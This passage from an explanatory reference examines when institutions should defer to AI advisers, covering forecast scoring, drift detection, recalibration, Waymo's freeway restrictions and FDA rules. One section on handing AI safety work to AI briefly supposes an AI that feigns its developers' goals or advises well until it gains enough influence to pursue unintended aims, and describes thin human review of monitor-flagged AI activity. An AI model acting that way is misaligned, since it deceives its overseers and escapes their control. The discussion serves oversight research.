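The reply is strong, but Bishop and Trout apply it to a rule that had already beaten human judgment in several populations. They say a rule is suspect if nobody has tested it on a wide variety of groups, particularly when nobody can explain why it works. They recommend testing a rule against experts, when possible, before using it for important decisions in a new domain, and regularly updating it with new outcomes. They think keeping a rule current will often matter more than working out when to override it. They accept that experts can sometimes improve on a rule when they have a well-supported theory of why it works,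 as doctors do for most of the items in a rule about the spread of prostate cancer.

A general-purpose adviser may have no record on the kind of decision being made. In that case, neither the adviser nor the person has proved more accurate in similar situations, so Bishop and Trout's reason for preferring one of them does not apply. A simple rule built for the decision may be better than either. A parole board with records of a few hundred recent cases could build one, and the older evidence supports this kind of procedure.

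The defender of AI can add that a more capable adviser may adapt faster than a person. Suppose a group's risk falls overnight from 30% to 15%, and an AI and a doctor both initially predict 30%. The AI halves its error every month, while the doctor takes six months to do the same. In the first month, both have an excess Brier loss of .0225. Over all months, the AI's losses total .03 and the doctor's total .11. But if the AI gets neither the new outcomes nor any news of the change, its loss stays at .0225 every month, and by the fifth month its total exceeds the doctor's total over all months.

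How fast an adviser adapts therefore depends on the information it receives as well as on how capable it is. To support the reply, researchers would need forecasts by the AI and the experts for the same cases, before and after a real change, along with the outcomes. They could then measure how much accuracy each lost and how long each took to recover. They would have to study several kinds of change, because an AI that quickly finds the text of a new law may still miss a gradual fall in crime.

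### Handing decisions to AI in AI development

AI safety researchers debate a more far-reaching kind of deference, in which AI systems would take over most of the work of making later AI systems safe. Joshua Clymer, one of these researchers, calls this "passing the buck".

*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out an early version of the argument. Developers could accept an AI adviser's conclusion that other AI systems are safe enough to use if its judgments about safety are at least as reliable as those of human decision-makers. The adviser would need to show expertise in machine learning and AI safety, along with good judgment and calibration "in a variety of contexts". According to *Safety Cases*, developers should find it easy to verify that the adviser is at least as competent and informed as the people it advises.

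An adviser's reliability about catastrophes is hard to observe because catastrophes are rare, even though its competence at research may be easy to observe. If an adviser approved 30 systems and none caused a catastrophe, the true rate of catastrophe among systems it approves could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Developers would therefore have to infer the adviser's reliability from its record on other questions, and the clinical-versus-actuarial studies do not support that inference from tested tasks to an untested one.

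Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* says that the AI systems people defer to would need good judgment even where feedback is poor or absent. They would also have to work faithfully on open-ended tasks that people can't effectively check, and that are far from any task developers could have checked in training and testing. Redwood Research still thinks full deference is probably the best available strategy if developers are in a great hurry and can't get more time, although it would bring huge risks. This argument rests on the lack of alternatives, so someone can accept it without believing that AI's record justifies such trust. Redwood Research also describes more limited forms of deference, such as deferring on some tasks while people keep control of others.

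The proposals also have to deal with a problem that Meehl's rules could not pose, because a points scale has no aims. An AI system might give good advice until it had enough influence to pursue goals its developers did not intend. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they rely on an AI not to do them serious harm, although it could. They hand over decisions when the AI acts on its own, or when a person formally approves its choices but in practice accepts whatever it recommends. A commenter on the essay points out that people could be confident that an AI is honest and obedient and still have good reason not to let it decide everything.

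An honest AI can also be wrong in conditions it has never encountered. In the discussion of Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, one participant expects that detecting an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals will be easier than dealing with "massive distribution shifts".

AI companies have already handed over a good deal of work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's AI, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the broad direction and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. But they review only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 records of AI activity that Anthropic's automated monitors flag each week. The companies can build a track record for much of this work because code either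 passes its tests or fails them. But a decision about which research to pursue may take years to evaluate, and nobody learns what the rejected projects would have produced.

### Predictions, values and open-ended choices

Even with a perfect forecast, the right decision depends on what a person values. Suppose an AI correctly tells two patients that an operation has a 70% chance of ending their chronic pain and a 2% chance of killing them. One patient would accept a 1-in-20 risk of death in exchange for certain relief, and the other would accept no more than 1 in 100. The operation makes sense for a patient whose limit is higher than .02/.70, or about 1 in 35, so the first patient should have it and the second should not, although both believe the same forecast.

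Institutions make similar choices when they set a threshold. When the attorney general raised the boundary between low and medium risk in PATTERN, more federal prisoners could earn extra credit toward release. A forecast could estimate how many of them would reoffend, but it could not determine how many new crimes are worth risking to shorten other people's time in prison.

Recht's objection that average scores leave out benefits to the individual is also about values. Meehl would answer that a doctor's successes can still be counted, even if the doctor's reasons differ from patient to patient. That is a good answer if everyone agrees on what counts as success, but a higher average on one measure cannot settle a disagreement about what to count.

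Another criticism is that treating a decision as a prediction problem can narrow the options people consider. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Angelina Wang and colleagues criticize using machine learning to predict what individuals will do and then basing decisions about them on those predictions. They argue that accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, and that the people in the training data often differ from those the system is used on. In a sentence that Recht quotes, they add that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem does not "help us discover better interventions". A court that asks only who will miss a hearing may never consider sending reminders or paying for transport.

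A general-purpose adviser may be better than a points scale here, because it can suggest reminders without being asked. But the clinical-versus-actuarial studies provide no evidence about how good such suggestions are. A court could test whether reminders work without deferring to the AI.

An AI could also try to predict what people value. It might learn from a patient's past choices how much risk the patient would accept, and researchers could check such predictions against what patients say. Doing this for a whole society is harder. According to *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, AI systems would have to learn people's judgments about what is right, infer the values behind those judgments, and then find a consensus among them. The essay predicts obstacles to inferring those values even with unlimited data and intelligence.

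Some people would hand over such decisions anyway. A newsletter from the research organization Forethought argues that, on several plausible views, a way of making decisions should be judged by the quality of the decisions rather than by whether people had a democratic say. It also suggests a compromise in which people stay involved in the decisions they care about most. Redwood Research would have AI systems manage urgent risks but leave to people the long-run choices about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

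Judging an AI by the quality of its decisions is difficult because somebody has to define quality. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes human agency as the capacity to "set and pursue every other value that we care about", and warns that people could lose it without any obvious sign. People can check an AI's forecasts against what happened, but if they also let it choose their aims, they can judge those choices only by values they still form for themselves.

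## Checking and limiting an AI adviser as conditions change

A test of an AI's forecasts measures their accuracy under the conditions at the time. An institution that defers to an AI because it once predicted better than the staff has to keep repeating the comparison. It also has to decide what to do when the comparison is out of date or shows that the staff predicted better.

### Scoring the AI and the person on the same cases

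To compare an AI fairly with staff, an institution collects predictions from both before anyone knows the outcomes. For a random sample of cases, a staff member and the AI each estimate a probability without seeing the other's estimate. The institution stores both estimates with the date and the AI's version. When the outcomes are known, an analyst scores both sets of predictions, and the process continues with new cases.

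The order matters because people tend to move toward an AI's answer once they have seen it. If they saw it before giving their own, the analyst would be comparing the AI's answer with one it had partly influenced.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient a 40% chance of readmission and the AI gives 20%. If the patient stays at home, the nurse's Brier score is .16 and the AI's is .04, so the AI is ahead by .12. If the patient returns, the scores are .36 and .64, so the nurse is ahead by .28. A single case can't show who forecasts better, so the analyst averages these differences over many cases.

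Recording probabilities as well as decisions avoids two problems that Hullman and colleagues describe. A doctor who diagnoses melanoma because it is the most likely explanation of a photograph has reasoned well, even if the patient turns out to have psoriasis. A doctor may also be right to follow up on melanoma when psoriasis is more likely, because missing a melanoma is so dangerous. A count of correct decisions would score both doctors as wrong if their patients had psoriasis.

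Statisticians call this kind of running check prequential testing. In 2021, Jenkins and colleagues noted that fields such as economic forecasting had long used it, but that researchers had not yet adopted it for clinical prediction models. They also point out that if a model changes with every new case, each version can be tested only on the next case, so they would validate the whole system of updates instead of each version. A customer whose AI provider keeps releasing new versions has much the same problem, and can at best build up a record for the series of versions.

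The method works only for outcomes that appear whatever the institution decides, so it can't score forecasts about defendants whom a court detains.

### How long it takes to notice a change

The following calculation is this reference's own. Suppose an AI gives every patient in some group a 10% risk, and the true risk has fallen to 7%. An analyst compares the observed rate with 10%, using the usual 5% significance level, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change. If p₀ is the predicted risk and p₁ the true one, the number of completed cases needed is about

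[(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

For 10% and 7%, this comes to 716 cases. A clinic with 20 such patients a month would need three years to collect them, and would then have to wait for the last outcomes. If the outcome is reoffending within a year, the whole process would take four years.

| Predicted risk | True risk | Cases needed | Time at 20 cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
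| 10% | 7% | 716 | 36 months |
| 10% | 5% | 239 | 12 months |
| 30% | 21% | 191 | 10 months |
| 30% | 15% | 64 | 3 months |

These figures assume that the risk drops at once and then stays constant. If it fell steadily from 10% to 7% over the three years, it would average 8.5%, and detecting the difference from 10% would take about 3,000 cases. When conditions change faster than cases accumulate, nobody can verify in time that the AI's predictions are still right.

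Finding out which of two forecasters is better can take even longer. Suppose the AI has adjusted to 7% and a doctor still predicts 10%. The AI has the better Brier score as long as the true rate is below 8.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The analyst therefore has to distinguish 7% from 8.5%, which takes about 2,300 cases, or more than nine years at 20 a month. A larger disagreement takes fewer cases to settle, about 180 if the AI correctly predicts 15% and the doctor predicts 30%.

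Checking more often does not remove the problem. An analyst who tested each quarter's new cases separately would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in three years if nothing had changed. Davis and colleagues warn that small health systems may be unable to tell a decline in accuracy from noise, and suggest that they monitor models together. Twenty clinics with 20 cases a month each would collect 716 cases in under two months. But pooling works only if the change is similar everywhere, since a fall in risk at one clinic would barely affect the combined rate.

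### Repairs, from the smallest to the largest

When a check finds a problem, the smallest repair is to reset the overall rate. In a logistic regression, the analyst changes only the intercept, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. Halving the odds, for example, lowers a 40% risk to 25% and a 10% risk to about 5%.

The next repair also rescales the predictions, which moves them closer together or further apart. Take the earlier example of a rule that gives half of the patients a 10% risk and the other half 50%, when the true rates are 20% and 40%. Its average is already correct, so changing the intercept alone would not help. But the formula

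new log-odds = −0.41 + 0.45 × old log-odds

turns 10% into about 20% and 50% into about 40%. Neither of these repairs changes the order in which the model ranks patients.

If the relative importance of the facts has changed, the analyst has to re-estimate their weights. The largest repair is to rebuild the model, perhaps with new predictors. Each step can correct more kinds of error than the one before, but it involves estimating more numbers and so requires a larger number of recent cases.

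*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) compared these repairs during the COVID-19 pandemic. It used the records of 34,912 patients in a New York health system to predict who would be alive after 28 days. Survival rose from 77.0% among the earlier patients to 89.1% among the 25,677 later ones, as treatments, vaccination and the virus changed. A model fitted to the earlier patients therefore predicted much too low a survival rate for the later ones.

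To keep the model current, the researchers measured its calibration in a window of 2,000 patients, which they moved forward 500 at a time. They updated the model whenever the calibration error, roughly the average gap between predicted and observed survival, exceeded three percentage points. The table shows the results for their main model on the later patients.

| Repair | Calibration error | AUC |
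|---|---|---|
| None | .119 | .758 |
| Reset the overall rate | .021 | .753 |
| Rescale the predictions | .016 | .755 |
| Re-estimate the weights | .014 | .749 |
| Re-estimate the weights and extend the model | .019 | .758 |

Resetting the overall rate improved calibration 93% as much as the best repair did. None of the repairs improved the ranking. Re-estimating a more flexible model based on decision trees calibrated it no better than a reset did and lowered its AUC from .762 to .749. Levy and colleagues chose rescaling for the main model because it needs data from fewer patients than the larger repairs and keeps the same predictors.

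This success depended on quick outcomes and many patients. The health system admitted about 1,400 patients a month on average, and each outcome was known after four weeks. A clinic with 20 patients a month would need more than eight years to see enough patients to fill one window. The study also compared models only with other models, so it can't show whether doctors adjusted to the rise in survival as quickly as the models did.

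Frequent updates also create a problem for users. Jenkins and colleagues observe that a patient's risk estimate may change because the model has changed, even if the patient's condition has not. They also mention a procedure that tests which repair the data support. In one study, it sometimes selected a revision of all the weights even with a small sample, so the smallest repair is not always enough.

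### Preparing a model for changes in advance

Where outcomes are rare or slow to appear, an alternative is to build a model that should lose less accuracy as conditions change. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents ADAPT, a method for doing this, and tests it on predicting suicide attempts within a year.

ADAPT fits a separate model to each past period and to a smaller set of current data. It then forms weighted mixtures of these models and keeps those that predict reasonably well on current cases it had set aside. The remaining mixtures represent possible futures, and ADAPT picks the model whose worst error across them is smallest.

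As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose a risk factor had a weight of .4 in the past and has a weight of .8 now, and any value between the two is plausible next year. A model that uses today's .8 could be off by as much as .4 next year. A model that uses .6 is off by .2 today but can't be off by more than that next year.

Xiong and colleagues tested ADAPT on 2005–2021 records from Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, and on records from Duke University's health system. The period included the pandemic and a switch to a new diagnostic coding system. They report that ADAPT was more stable than competing methods through both changes and lost less accuracy each year, without retraining on later data.

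The protection holds only if the future resembles a mixture of the past and the present. Xiong and colleagues say the match need not be exact, but a new treatment that reversed the effect of a risk factor could make the future very different from any such mixture. They also measured performance in their simulations by AUC, which does not measure calibration, so a hospital that used ADAPT would still have to check it.

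### What a customer of a general-purpose model can repair

A hospital may know how a model needs to be fixed but be unable to fix it. Davis and colleagues point out that licenses for commercial clinical models can forbid customers to recalibrate or retrain them, and that poor documentation of how a model was trained limits the options further. Some owners, however, update their models regularly. The American College of Surgeons revises its surgical risk models twice a year, and its calculator displays a banner about recent changes.

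Someone who rents a general-purpose model over the internet can't re-estimate its weights or rebuild it, because the provider holds the weights. A provider may sell some further training, and organizations can retrain models whose weights are public, but both options require outcome data that few customers have.

The two smallest repairs remain possible if the model gives numerical probabilities and the contract allows it, because an analyst can adjust a number after the model has produced it. If events that the model rates at 30% happen 20% of the time, the customer can read 30% as 20%. But this correction may not suit another version of the model. If the provider switches to a version whose 30% events do happen 30% of the time, a customer who still reads 30% as 20% will underestimate how likely they are.

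A customer can also give the model new information, such as a revised guideline or last month's readmission rate. This may help, but the customer must score the results to know how much. The customer can also use the model's answer as one predictor in a small rule of their own, and re-estimate the rule's weights whenever enough outcomes have arrived.

### Warning signs that need no outcomes

Because outcomes are slow to arrive, many monitoring systems track the inputs instead. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that compares data from different months or hospitals. The software calculates a distance between each pair of batches, from 0 if their distributions are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. It is meant to prevent "silent failures", in which a model's predictions become unreliable without any warning.

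The readmission rule described earlier, which uses only a patient's age, shows how such a distance can mislead. If 80% of patients are younger at one hospital and 20% are at another, the distance between the hospitals is .53, which looks alarming even though the rule is correct at both. If a home-care program halves the older patients' risk, the rule overestimates that risk, but the distance is 0 because the ages have not changed.

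Input monitoring can therefore give false alarms and miss real problems. Some inputs are more useful to monitor than others. Kopanitsa found that missing data tracked the decline in calibration much more closely than patients' demographics did. The software from Fernández-Narro and colleagues includes a second test that trains models on one batch of data and measures their accuracy on others, but this test requires outcome data.

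Combining the two kinds of signal can save money. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested a policy for maintaining a credit model on 1.35 million loans. The policy recalibrates the model after moderate changes in the inputs if calibration has worsened, and retrains it after severe ones. It cut costs by about 73% compared with retraining every year, with a modest loss in the model's ability to rank loans by risk. However, they assumed that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration, and set the policy's thresholds using changes observed over the whole test period, which a lender could not have known in advance. The policy also does nothing when the inputs have barely changed, even if calibration has failed, so it would not have responded to the problem in the home-care program.

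Customers of a general-purpose model can also run a quick weekly check, in which staff submit the same few hundred old cases and compare the answers with the previous ones. If the answers shift by more than their usual random variation, the provider has probably changed something, and the old track record may no longer apply. This check detects changes in the model but not in the conditions in which it is used.

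A rise in disagreement between the AI and the staff is also worth investigating, because measuring it doesn't require outcome data. But it doesn't show which of them has become less accurate. And if both learned from the same outdated cases, they may still agree when both are wrong.

### Abstention and prediction intervals

Some systems abstain when their confidence is low and refer the case to a person. Suppose an AI gives a diagnosis only when it is at least 90% confident, and it was right in 95% of those cases. That figure holds for new patients only if they resemble the old ones. If a change makes patients look unusual, the AI's confidence may fall and it may abstain more often. In concept shift, the patients look the same, so the AI will answer just as often but be wrong more often. A referral also helps only if the person is more accurate than the AI on the referred cases, which may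 be the hardest ones.

Conformal prediction provides a more formal guarantee. Its standard version uses past cases that the model was not trained on. For each case, an analyst records a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a higher score means a worse prediction. With 99 past cases and a target of including the correct answer 90% of the time, the analyst takes the 90th-lowest score as the threshold. If it is .85, the system lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For numerical forecasts, the same approach produces a range instead of a list.

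If the old and new cases are exchangeable, the list will include the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model is poor. Exchangeability means that the order of the cases carries no information, so a new case is no more likely than an old one to have a high score. This requires both stationarity and an unchanged mix of cases.

Even without any shift, the guarantee holds only on average across patients. Hullman and colleagues note that applied researchers sometimes misread it as applying to each patient. If a fifth of patients are unusual, a system could include the right diagnosis for only 70% of them and 95% of the other patients, and still reach 90% overall. Other versions guarantee the rate within groups chosen in advance, but they need more data.

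Researchers have also adapted the method to changing conditions. One approach gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, which requires some knowledge of how the population has changed. Another lengthens the lists after recent misses and shortens them after successes. The second can respond to concept shift, but only after the misses are discovered, so it has the same delay as any other check on outcomes. It may also restore the 90% by making the lists so long that they don't help the doctor.

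### Keeping a system to conditions it can handle

If nobody can measure accuracy quickly enough, an institution can restrict an AI to conditions in which it has a good record. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, is an example with a system that is very good on average. According to the company's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (described in Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

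An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large advantage for Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. But ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the advantage varied by city, with a crash rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco.

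*Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (Planetizen, 2026) recounts that freeways were expected to be easy for self-driving cars because they have no jaywalkers or unprotected left turns. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025, but paused them in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the trips resumed in late July.

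The problem came back, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then suspended freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says none of these incidents caused a collision or an injury, so a record of crashes alone would not have revealed the problem.

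At the end of November, Waymo's cars were still off the freeways. The company had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and was still working on a permanent fix. California will keep its restrictions until Waymo shows that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

The cars' trouble on freeways was specifically with closed lanes, but Waymo couldn't rely on them to avoid lanes they didn't recognize as closed, so it had to use a cruder limit that it could enforce. A hospital faces the same choice with an AI adviser that can't tell which patients a new treatment has affected. Because the hospital can't rely on the AI to abstain for those patients, it can stop using the AI on every ward that offers the treatment until results are available.

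A repair also needs testing before the limit is lifted. Federal investigators are examining whether an earlier software update failed to keep Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Sataua interviewed, says Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so miles recorded by older versions may not reflect how the current version performs.

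### Rules for medical AI that changes after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of the software sold for diagnosis or treatment. Manufacturers generally need new permission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Applying this rule to every update would make frequent retraining impractical, so in December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to approve planned changes in advance.

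A manufacturer can now submit an optional "predetermined change control plan" with its product. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. A system does not need another assessment for changes that the provider planned and the first assessment covered. The act also requires providers to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's life. These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices.

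Under US rules, a manufacturer that leaves its software unchanged needs no new permission, even if the patients or medical practice have changed. It must report serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but unlike the Department of Justice with PATTERN, it has no general duty to measure accuracy again every year. A general-purpose model that nobody markets for medical use normally falls outside the device rules, even if doctors consult it about patients. A hospital would have to run the accuracy checks itself.
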